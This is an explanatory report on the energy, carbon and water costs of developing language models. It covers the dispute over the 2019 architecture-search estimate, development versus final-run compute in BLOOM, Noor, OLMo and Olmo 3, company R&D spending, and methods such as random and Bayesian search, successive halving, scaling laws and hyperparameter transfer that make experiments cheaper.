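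The five-car estimate is too low for the largest recent models. Luccioni and colleagues cite developers' own reports of 1,248 tons for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tons for Meta's Llama 3 models, equivalent to about 22 and 200 cars. They also list 0.3 tons for a tiny 20-million-parameter version of Olmo. Emissions vary too much between models for any single figure to represent the training of AI models in general.

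### Who was right

Google had reasons to want a lower number. Fortune (2021) reported that its two heads of AI ethics, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs in a dispute over criticisms of large language models, including their environmental impact. Jeff Dean, a senior Google executive, co-wrote the correction. In the podcast, Strubell described the 2022 paper as essentially public relations. But readers can check the factor of 18.7 against the published description of the search, and they have to rely on Google's word only for the chip's power and the details of the data centre.

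Patterson and colleagues call the 2019 error understandable, since outsiders had no access to Google's internal information. In an online thread, Strubell grants that Google's estimates are "technically more correct" but attributes this mainly to proprietary data, such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. Lack of access to internal data explains only the smaller part of the error. Carbon intensity made no difference, and the developers had published the sizes of the model and the batches, though Patterson and colleagues admit that these details were scattered over several subsections and hard to put together.

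Strubell also replied that the 2019 paper had stated its assumptions about hardware and electricity, and had left the TPU emissions blank rather than giving a guess. That is a fair defence of the method, but Strubell did not mention the two assumptions that mattered most, the batch size and the size of the model in the search.

The correction leaves the rest of the 2019 table largely intact. For one run of Transformer (big) on P100s, Google's figure is 136 kg, higher than the original 87 kg. The 35.6 tons for the team's own project comes from job logs that record the number and length of runs, so only the power and the electricity supply are uncertain. If that estimate is roughly right, a small university team's experiments for one paper emitted about eleven times as much as Google's search.

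Although the search emitted far less than first estimated, training a large model can still emit a lot. At Strubell's suggestion, Patterson and colleagues added data on five large language models to their 2021 paper. A single training run of one of them, GPT-3, emitted 552 tons, nearly twice the mistaken figure for the search. That figure supports Strubell's complaint in the thread that returning to the old estimate distracts from newer and much larger models.

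Google has the better case on the value of the search. Strubell and colleagues had presented it as a large expense for a gain of 0.1 BLEU, but the new design also took less energy to train. By Google's calculation, using it in Meena saved about 15 times the emissions of the search, which implies that it cut Meena's training energy by a third. If it had cut that energy by only a quarter, the reduction measured on translation, it would have saved about ten times the search's emissions, and the search would still have been worthwhile.

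However, the energy saved depends on the size of the later training runs. Patterson and colleagues write that a search is a net gain if developers train the resulting model "more than a few times". For the translation model, each run saves only about 10 kWh, so it would take about 750 runs to save the 7.5 MWh that the search used. If nobody uses a search's result in a large model, the search may never save as much energy as it used.

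The 88-fold error came from misjudging what had actually run. Estimates made with the right inputs are typically much closer, though their errors can still be substantial. Patterson and colleagues compared two online calculators with their own figures for the models in the 2021 paper. One calculator's results ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times Google's figures, and the other's from 0.91 to 2.42 times.

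Both sides conclude that authors should measure and publish the energy use and emissions of their own experiments. Patterson and colleagues made this their first recommendation and write that the mistaken estimate of the search led them to it. Strubell had made a similar request when Google sought comments on its draft, asking the company to report the actual numbers so that other researchers could use them.

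## How much of the energy goes to experiments before the final run

Published energy figures usually cover only the final run, meaning the training run, or chain of runs, that produces the released model. Development compute is the computation used before and around it, such as hyperparameter searches, ablations, trials of data mixtures and failed runs. Strubell and colleagues (2019) counted both for their own sentence-analysis model, and they knew of no earlier such analysis in NLP.

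The model, LISA (Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention), labels parts of speech, finds the grammatical links between words and identifies who did what to whom. It won a best-paper award at EMNLP in 2018. Over 172 days, the team ran 4,789 jobs in 123 small grid searches, which try every combination of a few hyperparameter values. The jobs lasted 52 hours on average and used 9,998 days, or 27 years, of GPU time in total.

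| | GPU-hours | Electricity | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 120 | $5 | $52 to $175 |
| Tuning for a new dataset (24 jobs) | 2,880 | $118 | $1,238 to $4,205 |
| The whole project | 239,942 | $9,870 | $103,000 to $350,000 |

Developing the NLP model LISA took 2,000 times as much GPU time as training it once. Tuning LISA for a new dataset takes only about 1 percent of the GPU time that the original project used.

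A ratio of 2,000 is possible only when a single run uses little energy. If OpenAI had spent 2,000 times the energy of GPT-3's final run on experiments, it would have used 2.6 TWh, roughly three to four times as much as Google used for all its training in 2020. Developers of large models therefore do most of their experiments on smaller ones, and they report much lower ratios.

### BLOOM, Noor and the first OLMo models

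BLOOM is a language model built in a year-long project called BigScience. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) added up the energy the project used on Jean Zay, a French public computer cluster. The total was 1,163 MWh. The final run used 433 MWh, or 37 percent, and a trial model with 104 billion parameters used another 23 percent. Work on a model of about 1 billion parameters used 159 MWh, nearly twice as much as work on one of 13 billion. Evaluation used less than 4 percent.

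Some of the other 63 percent was not strictly development, because the project also released some of the smaller models, and the runs that produced them were final runs for the people who use them. The final run's share falls to 31 percent when measured in GPU-hours instead of energy, because many of the experiments used V100 chips, which the calculation puts at about 300 W each, compared with 400 W for the A100s used in the final run.

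*BLOOM* (2022), the model's technical paper, cites a similar estimate for Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size. OPT's developers thought experiments, baselines and ablations roughly doubled its footprint.

Noor, a set of Arabic models with up to 13 billion parameters, is at the other extreme, with experiments using about a fifth of the combined energy for experiments and main training. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) reports 10.7 MWh for experiments and 41.6 MWh for the four main training runs. It also covers data storage, laptops and flights. The team kept its experiments small, with no more than 1.5 billion parameters and at most a fifth as much text as the final models. It calculated the training energy from the models' size and an assumed chip speed, so the figure excludes restarts and failures in the main runs.

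Noor's experiments ran in Luxembourg, on electricity that emits 60 g per kWh, and caused 0.65 tons of carbon emissions, less than 2 percent of the project's 36.5 tons. The project trained its three largest models in the United Arab Emirates, on electricity that emits 600 g per kWh. Three return trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi by four scientists emitted ten times as much as all the experiments. Lakim and colleagues would have reported 6.4 tons for the same experiments if they had run them on their own cluster.

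The next detailed account came from the Allen Institute for AI. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the institute's first OLMo models, which range from 20 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers logged the power used by the GPUs on one server throughout each run and multiplied it by the number of servers. The series caused 493 tons of emissions: 312 from final runs, 159 from 813 development runs and 22 from manufacturing the hardware.

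Development used 459 MWh and the final runs 913 MWh. The paper therefore reports development as about half of training, or a third of the total. Later writers have misread the half as a share of the total. Morand and colleagues, whose estimates leave out development runs, cite the paper for the statement that such runs can account for at least half of a model's total footprint. The institute's own paper on Olmo 3 also gives the earlier figure as about 50 percent of total compute.

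The boundary between the two categories is also imprecise. The 913 MWh includes about 84 MWh for models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those models as development would raise development's share from 33 to 40 percent.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Morrison and colleagues give the fullest account so far in their study of Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes as an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Think model, which writes out its reasoning first.

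| | GPU-hours | Emissions (tCO2e) | Water (thousand litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1.49 million | 647 | 2,512 |
| Development | 6.85 million | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Generating training data | 4.87 million | 675 | 2,621 |
| Manufacturing of the hardware | | 172 | 40 |
| Total | 13.2 million | 4,251 | 15,887 |

Developing Olmo 3 used about 12.3 GWh of electricity, nearly ten times as much as GPT-3's final run. Its emissions were more than eight times those of the first OLMo series, but part of that increase comes from better accounting, because the earlier paper did not apply the factor of 1.74 for equipment other than GPUs. Without that factor, Olmo 3's emissions would be about 2,500 tons, or five times the earlier total.

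Development took 82.2 percent of the GPU-hours and 80.9 percent of the GPU energy. Both figures leave out data generation, in which existing models wrote training examples for Olmo 3 and the team filtered out problems that were too easy. Data generation is hard to classify, and development's share of the electricity rises to 84 percent if it is counted as development or falls to 68 percent if it is counted as part of making the released models.

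GPU-hours are also a poor measure of the energy used to generate the data. The team generated it on Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD chips, and counted each half of a chip as a GPU drawing 200 W, compared with about 600 W for an H100. As a result, data generation took more than three times as many GPU-hours as the final runs but caused about the same emissions.

In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next word in 6 trillion tokens of text. Mid-training continued this on a smaller, carefully chosen collection. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The table covers both sizes and both versions, in thousands of GPU-hours.

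| Stage | Final runs | Development | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 36 | 467 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 80 | 830 | 91.3% |
| Total | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

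Experiments make up the smallest share of pretraining because its final runs are so large. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.05 million GPU-hours, 71 percent of the total for all final runs. A DPO run takes a few hundred GPU-hours, so the team could try many, as Strubell and colleagues could with LISA.

A stage with a high percentage can still use little energy. DPO took less than 1 percent of all GPU-hours, so eliminating its experiments would barely change the total. Three-quarters of the development time went to pretraining, mid-training and data mixing. The team spent 2.4 million GPU-hours on data mixing, largely to decide what text to use in a stage whose final runs took 62,000.

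Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth in the development share to having more stages, each with its own settings to choose. The table only partly supports this. The share would still be 79 percent without any post-training, and the first OLMo project also included mid-training experiments. Most of the increase seems to come from running far more experiments on the early stages. The increase is also larger than the paper reports, because the paper starts from the misread 50 percent. Development actually rose from a third of total energy to four-fifths.

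### Why reasoning models cost more to post-train

Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 17 times as much energy as post-training the Instruct model. Nearly all the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check.

| Energy for the 32-billion-parameter final runs (kWh) | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
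| Supervised fine-tuning of this version only | | 875 |
| DPO | 499 | 441 |
| Updating the model | 12,148 | 768 |
| Generating answers | 85,817 | 3,575 |
| Total | 98,464 | 5,659 |

The Think model's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, and it trained for more steps than the Instruct model. As a result, it learned from 18.7 billion tokens of its own output, 33 times as many. Morrison and colleagues compare the energy per token to that of serving a model to users. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of energy because it needs so many tokens.

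Reinforcement learning used extra energy but improved results, raising scores over the models after DPO by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning.

The factor of 17 applies only to this pair of models, and only to the steps they do not share. Both models first went through the same fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which took 24,864 kWh. Counting that energy for both models reduces the factor to 4. If pretraining and the other shared stages are also counted, the Think model used only 6 percent more energy than the Instruct model. For the 7-billion-parameter models, post-training energy differed by a factor of 1.8. The smaller Instruct model's generators ran for 3,305 GPU-hours but supplied only about 200,000 training tokens per hour, compared with 1.8 million for the smaller Think model. The ratio between two models therefore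 depends partly on how efficiently a team used its chips.

Reinforcement learning took 8 percent of the GPU-hours in the final runs but 17 percent of all GPU-hours, including development, because the team repeated it many times while choosing rewards and settings.

During these repeated runs, the GPUs that update the model were also idle 75 percent of the time, because generating a batch of answers took about eight times as long as learning from it. Adding more generators does not fully solve the problem, because a few very long answers can hold up the whole batch. The team had already removed some waste by starting a new answer as soon as one finished, which it estimates avoided a loss of 54 percent.

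Idle chips make GPU-hours a misleading measure of energy. In the final run of the large Think model, the chips that updated the model were idle some of the time, and they accounted for 28 percent of the post-training GPU-hours but 12 percent of the energy. Chips still draw some power while they wait, and nobody else can use them. If these chips were idle equally often during development, they spent about 350,000 GPU-hours waiting, almost a quarter of the GPU-hours for all of Olmo 3's final runs.

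Idle power was also large in the BLOOM project. While BLOOM was training, Luccioni and colleagues measured a draw of 200 kW on its part of Jean Zay. Of this, 64 kW was the power the servers draw when switched on but running nothing, and another 27 kW went to the network, storage and cooling. Over the 118 days of the final run, 200 kW comes to about 568 MWh, roughly 30 percent more than the 433 MWh they calculated from the GPUs' rated power. Their total for the project's experiments also leaves out the idle power and the power for network, storage and cooling.

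### Estimates from company accounts

The largest developers do not publish logs like these, but some of their spending is known. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on R&D computing with the estimated cost of their final runs.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
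|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final runs from the number of FLOPs used to train each released model. They assumed that the chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and more slowly in reinforcement learning, and that a GPU-hour cost $1.50 to $3.00.

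The OpenAI figure is less certain. Epoch AI based the total on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents spread $1 billion of research computing costs over "multiple years", and Epoch assumed two, which makes $2 billion of the $5 billion. The cost of the largest final run, GPT-4.5, is just as uncertain. Epoch assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which gives about $130 million if both values are low and $1.2 billion if both are high. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's total, so the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the spending seems safe, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

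One video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run costs. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the company's share for final runs to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This figure understates the share for the remaining models, because Denain and Wu could not also subtract the research spending on video.

Morrison and colleagues note that their result for Olmo 3 fits this range, with final runs at 17.8 percent of GPU-hours. It still fits if data generation counts as research, as in the company estimates, since final runs then took 16 percent of Olmo 3's electricity. But the comparison is inexact, because company research budgets also include basic research and models that are never released, while the Olmo 3 log covers one family of models. The agreement is good evidence that final runs are a small part of modern development, but weaker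 evidence for any particular percentage.

At the largest companies, these percentages represent a lot of energy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and about half of the computing in 2025 went to research and training. If capacity averaged 1.2 GW over the year and ran at full load, that half would have used about 5 TWh, more than 400 times the total for Olmo 3. Actual use was probably lower, since chips rarely run at full load all year. If final runs again took about a tenth of this energy, published figures for those runs would leave out the rest.

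### Why no single multiplier works

The accounts give very different ratios of total energy to final-run energy, so a reader who knows only the final run's energy can't rely on a standard factor to estimate the total.

| Project | What the ratio measures | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | GPU-hours | 2,000 |
| BLOOM | Energy | 2.7 |
| Noor | Energy, experiments and training only | 1.3 |
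| First OLMo models | Energy | 1.5 |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours, without data generation | 5.6 |
| MiniMax, Z.ai, OpenAI | Money | 4.4, 8.1, 10.4 |

Some of the variation comes from whether the share is measured in money, FLOPs or energy. Denain and Wu warn that research tends to use chips less fully than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments. Suppose a company spends 90 percent of its computing budget on research, with chips at 15 percent of their peak speed, and 10 percent on final runs, with chips at 30 percent. The final runs then perform 18 percent of the FLOPs. Their share of the energy would probably be between 10 and 18 percent, because a half-idle chip draws less power than a busy one, but more than half as much.

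Carbon emissions and water consumption are not always proportional to energy use, because experiments and final runs often take place on different clusters. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used 1.5 times as much energy as the 7-billion-parameter one but consumed 4.4 times as much water. The main reason is that the larger model was trained in Iowa, where generating a kilowatt-hour consumes more than twice as much water as at the institute's cluster in Texas.

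The sample is also small. Only five of these projects have logs or detailed accounts of their computing, and two come from the Allen Institute. Strubell worked on both of those and on LISA. Teams that publish such records may not be typical. An institute that wants to explain its choices to other researchers may run more ablations than a company that only needs a working model. A company at the frontier also has fewer published results to copy. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

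For a large language model built in several stages, the total energy used is very likely several times that of the final run. The multiple for Olmo 3 is not a reliable estimate for older models or for small projects that fine-tune someone else's model.

### Development is not the same as waste

Development experiments can save energy later, so a development share of 82 percent does not show that four-fifths of the energy was unnecessary. Without experiments, the Olmo 3 team would have had to guess the data mixture and learning rate for a pretraining run of a million GPU-hours, and a bad guess might have meant repeating the run. BigScience used its smaller models to choose BLOOM's architecture and hyperparameters. Google's architecture search was also entirely development, but Google calculated that it prevented far more emissions than it caused.

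Development's share of the energy can rise while the total falls. Suppose a team spends 4 GWh on experiments and 1 GWh on the final run, so development uses 80 percent. If the team spends another 0.2 GWh on experiments and finds a way to halve the final run's energy, the total falls from 5 GWh to 4.7 GWh, but development's share rises to 89 percent. A team could also lower the share by experimenting less and training a worse model for longer.

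Published experiments can also save other groups from repeating them. This favours the Allen Institute's approach, since anyone can reuse its data and training recipes. When a company keeps its experiments secret, only its own models benefit, and its competitors may run many of the same tests.

Some development compute is wasted. At least one LISA job crashed, and the Olmo 3 total includes failed runs. But the published totals do not separate failures and programming errors from experiments the team learned from, so readers cannot tell how much energy a more careful team would have saved.

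### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now plan experiments, write the code and launch the runs. Morrison and colleagues expect that this kind of automated research could further raise the ratio of experiments to final training, but they give no estimate. In their 2025 paper, they had already raised a similar concern about older tools that automatically train many models to find a good one.

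Leading developers have strong reasons to automate research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, describes the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By this account, Anthropic believes it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion, though much of that computing will presumably serve customers.

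An agent uses energy by generating text and by running experiments. The Olmo 3 data allow a rough estimate of the first. Generating answers for the large Think model took about 4.6 kWh per million tokens used in training, about what one H100 uses in just under four hours, including its share of the server and building. The final DPO run for the small Think model used 190 kWh, among the least of any run in the project. An agent similar in size to the large model could therefore write several million tokens while planning and checking such a run and add only about a tenth to its energy use. The most capable agents probably run on larger models and use more, but except in very small experiments, total energy use should depend mostly on the number and size of the runs they launch.

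Whether agents increase total energy use depends on what limits research now. If a laboratory's chips are already constantly busy, agents mainly change which experiments run. If chips often sit idle until someone reads the last result and sets up the next job, an agent can fill those gaps, and the same hardware will use more electricity. The lower utilisation that Denain and Wu describe suggests that such gaps exist. A laboratory that gets more useful results from each chip also has a reason to buy more of them, which is another example of the rebound effect.

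## Whether fewer and smaller experiments give the same answers

A team can spend less energy on development by running fewer experiments or by making each one smaller. The case for Green AI depends on these experiments being informative, but critics argue that results from small models often don't hold for large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which predictions from models of 100 million parameters or fewer proved unreliable. They attribute most such failures to badly chosen hyperparameters rather than small size. If they are right, the two ways of saving energy partly conflict, because small models need more runs to tune.

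### Random and Bayesian search

The 243-run grid search described earlier tries only three values of each hyperparameter. If only the learning rate affects the score much, the search tests three learning rates 81 times each. Random search draws a new value for every hyperparameter in every run, so nine random runs would test nine learning rates.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared random search with grid search on eight collections of small images, using networks with seven hyperparameters. Eight random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that averaged 100 trials. Only one to four of the seven hyperparameters mattered much for any one collection. The learning rate always mattered, but the others that mattered varied between collections, so a researcher could not have known in advance which ones to leave out of the grid.

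The number of random trials needed depends on how common good settings are. If a share p of all settings is good enough, the chance that T trials include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

Eight random trials have a 90 percent chance of finding a good setting if a quarter of all settings are good, but only an 8 percent chance if 1 percent are, in which case a 95 percent chance takes about 300 trials. Widening the search can therefore take many more trials. When Bergstra and Bengio added the choice of how to prepare the images, random search needed 32 trials instead of eight to beat the grid consistently. Expert judgement can still help. For a more complicated network with 32 hyperparameters, random search matched a mixture of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets, did better on one and did worse on two.

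Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the trials so far. The model predicts the score of each untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the search uses both to choose the next trial. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which each team's program had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. Random search would have needed about 15,500 trials, 121 times as many, to match the winner's average score.

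The 121-fold saving from Bayesian search reflects how slowly random search finds the last few points of improvement, and few researchers would run enough random trials to get them. A researcher who now runs 128 random trials therefore could not expect the same result from one or two Bayesian ones. The saving also depends on the software, because the best ready-made package matched about 2,800 random trials and the weakest only 156. The competition used standard models that are quick to train, such as decision trees, so the savings for language models may be different. There was probably still room for some saving. Turner and colleagues cite a survey of two machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, where only 6 to 7 percent of papers used anything other than manual, random or grid search.

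### Stopping poor runs early

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, apply successive halving, which trains every candidate setting briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer and repeats until one is left. Each round gets an equal share of the budget. For example, 16 candidates and a budget of 64 GPU-hours give four rounds of 16 GPU-hours each.

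| Round | Candidates | Added hours for each | Total hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

Training all 16 candidates for 15 hours each would take 240 GPU-hours, so halving saves 73 percent. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's tests on small models, halving typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than standard methods. On a film-recommendation task, dividing the budget equally among the candidates took two to eight times as long as halving.

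Successive halving can discard the best setting if that setting starts slowly. Nobody knows in advance how fast a run's loss will settle, so no method can reject a candidate with certainty. But Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that, for the same budget, halving cannot do much worse than dividing the time equally among the candidates.

### The best model can depend on the budget

Schwartz and colleagues wanted papers to report results across a range of budgets. A method for doing so comes from *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), which estimates the best score a researcher can expect after n random trials. It uses the scores from a search the researcher has already run, so it needs no extra training:

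expected best score = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over every score v in the search, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The chance that all n trials score v or less is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, so the bracket gives the chance that the best of them is exactly v.

Suppose model A scored 80, 82, 84 and 86 in four trials, and model B scored 60, 70, 80 and 90. The best of two trials of B is 60, 70, 80 or 90 with probabilities of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so its expected value is 81.3.

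| Trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 83.0 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Model B | 75.0 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 86.2 |

By this estimate, A is the better choice for up to three trials and B for four. But Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula is biased and tends to give values that are too low. It can count the same trial more than once, which is why B's value after four trials is 86.2 although the best of its four trials scored 90. An unbiased estimate, which averages over sets of different trials, already puts B ahead after three trials, by 87.5 to 85.5.

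The best model also changed with the budget in real comparisons. *Show Your Work* tested two sentence sentiment classifiers with 50 trials each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had higher expected accuracy until about ten trials, when a neural network overtook it. Their best scores were 39.8 and 40.5 percent, respectively. Each logistic regression run took less than two seconds on an ordinary processor, while each neural network run took 39 seconds on a GPU. On another sentiment task, simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours, ELMo with fixed parameters for budgets between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo for a budget of ten days.

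Researchers who use AI to write their code may need to set explicit limits on how much computation the code uses. *On the Carbon Footprint of Economic Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Alonso-Robisco, Esparcia and Jareño, 2026) tested different prompts for an AI assistant writing a program that sorts research papers into topics, and measured the program's running time and estimated emissions. General requests for "green" code had no reliable effect. Prompts with explicit limits and decision rules gave large, stable reductions and equivalent topics. The measurements leave out the energy used by the assistant itself, and sorting papers takes much less computation than training a language model. Still, it is easy to give an agent a maximum number of trials and a rule for stopping.

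### Shorter tasks and scaling laws

A proxy experiment is a small experiment used to predict the result of a large one. The Evolved Transformer search used a smaller version of its real task, and the later search that produced Primer used a shorter one. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for the design that performed best after 24 hours of training on a TPU. An ordinary Transformer came within 90 percent of its 24-hour result after seven hours, so the search trained candidates for at most seven hours and stopped weaker ones earlier. The average candidate trained for 1.1 hours, which reduced the compute needed to search about 25,000 candidates by a factor of 21.

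The search used models of about 35 million parameters, but the gains held at 1.9 billion, where Primer needed a third of the computation to match an ordinary Transformer. Most of the gain came from two changes to the design. A third change, a wider inner layer, helped a lot at 35 million parameters but less in larger models, so the team left it out. Nobody trained the rejected designs at full size, so we can't tell how often the search discarded a design, based on the short task, that would have done better.

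A scaling law uses several small sizes to predict the result at a large one. The usual form is:

loss = ε + a ÷ pᵅ + b ÷ dᵝ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training text, and ε is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers estimate ε, a, b, α and β from small runs, then put the large run's p and d into the formula to predict its loss.

Lourie and colleagues fitted this law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. With four hyperparameter settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy. With 64, the law appeared but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices, such as how to count parameters, made much less difference.

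Small models need more trials because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If each trial picks settings at random, four trials have a 73 percent chance of finding such a setting for the larger model but only a 28 percent chance for the smaller one. The smaller model needs 16 trials to reach 73 percent.

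The small experiments still take far less computation. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model's size, computation grows with the square of that size, so a run at 4 million parameters takes about a thousandth of the computation of one at 134 million. Running four times as many experiments at the smaller size would still take less than 1% of the computation. The smallest models in the study trained in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs would take less than 256 GPU-hours, about a thousandth of what Strubell and colleagues used for their sentence-analysis model.

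This is good evidence for Green AI, but 268 million parameters is very small by current standards, and small errors compound when researchers extend the law further. Lourie and colleagues therefore trust small experiments more for qualitative conclusions than for exact predictions. Their example is where to put normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a Transformer. The field took years to settle on putting these layers before each block, and the small experiments also showed that this placement works better as models grow.

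Performance on particular tasks is harder to predict than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could produce a completely different trend.

### Copying settings from a small model

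A team can use a small model to choose a large model's hyperparameters, but copying them unchanged often fails. In one ordinary network, the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold as the layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoid this by rescaling each layer so that the best settings stay almost the same at any width.

They explain the idea with a sum of n random numbers multiplied by a constant c. The typical size of the sum grows with √n, so the best c shrinks by the same factor. If the best c for 100 numbers is 0.3, the best for 10,000 is about 0.03, and copying 0.3 would make the result ten times too large. The solution is to write c as α ÷ √n and tune α, which is 3 in both cases. For a network trained with Adam, a common optimiser, the corresponding rule halves the learning rate of the hidden and output layers when the width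 doubles, but leaves the input layer's unchanged. The method also rescales the output layer's starting values.

| Large model | Small model | Cost of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Five full-size runs | BLEU 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning at full size |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | About one full-size run | Loss 1.683, against 1.731 for published settings |
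| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of one full-size run | Loss 1.98, against 2.03 for original settings |

Each BERT trial took about 1/220 of the computation of a full run, so the team could test 256 settings with roughly the computation needed to train BERT-large once. When they copied the settings without rescaling, training broke down in all four reported cases (two translation models and two sizes of BERT).

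The translation experiment gives the best evidence of reliability, because the team repeated the whole search 25 times. Even at the 25th percentile, settings tuned on the small model gave a BLEU of 35.27, while settings tuned directly on the large one gave 33.62. The same budget allowed 64 trials of the small model but only five of the large one. In a similar test on a larger translation model, the transferred settings only matched the developers' defaults.

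The GPT-3 comparison is weaker. Yang and colleagues discovered afterwards that their rerun with the original settings had used a different form of attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another. The new model also trained at higher numerical precision, and these differences may explain part of its advantage. The method does not transfer settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, and may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets. According to Lourie and colleagues, several transfer methods work reasonably well partly because large models are less sensitive to their settings, so an approximate value is often good enough.

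### Choosing training data by small trials

Data experiments were among the largest costs of Olmo 3. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models can guide the choice of training data. They prepared 25 versions of the training text and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts. They compared the datasets in pairs and counted how often the small models did better with the dataset that produced the better billion-parameter model.

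Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly identified which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each small run takes about 2 percent of the computation of a full-size one, so testing all 25 datasets takes a little over half the computation of training one full-size model. Eight methods based on scaling laws did no better for the same computation. That is somewhat surprising, because a ranking at one size cannot show whether one dataset will overtake another in larger models. Some of the errors probably matter little, since repeated billion-parameter runs on the same data could differ by about two points.

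The reliability of small trials also depended on the test. Results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with 0.001 percent of the full computation, but results on SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning, were hard to predict at every size. Small models get most difficult questions wrong, so their accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the data. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions from the probability that a model gave to the right answer, even when it chose another. With this measure, small models identified the better data more than 80 percent of the time on several tests, including two of programming, using 0.01 percent of the full computation. The measure did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics tests.

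The 80 percent figure may not hold for developers who tune their final model. DataDecide set hyperparameters by the same rules for every dataset, but the best settings depend on the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one dataset, the second with more duplicates removed. The first version gave better results at one learning rate, and the second gave better results at a slightly higher one.

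They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step:

change in loss ≈ −η × g + (η² ÷ 2) × h

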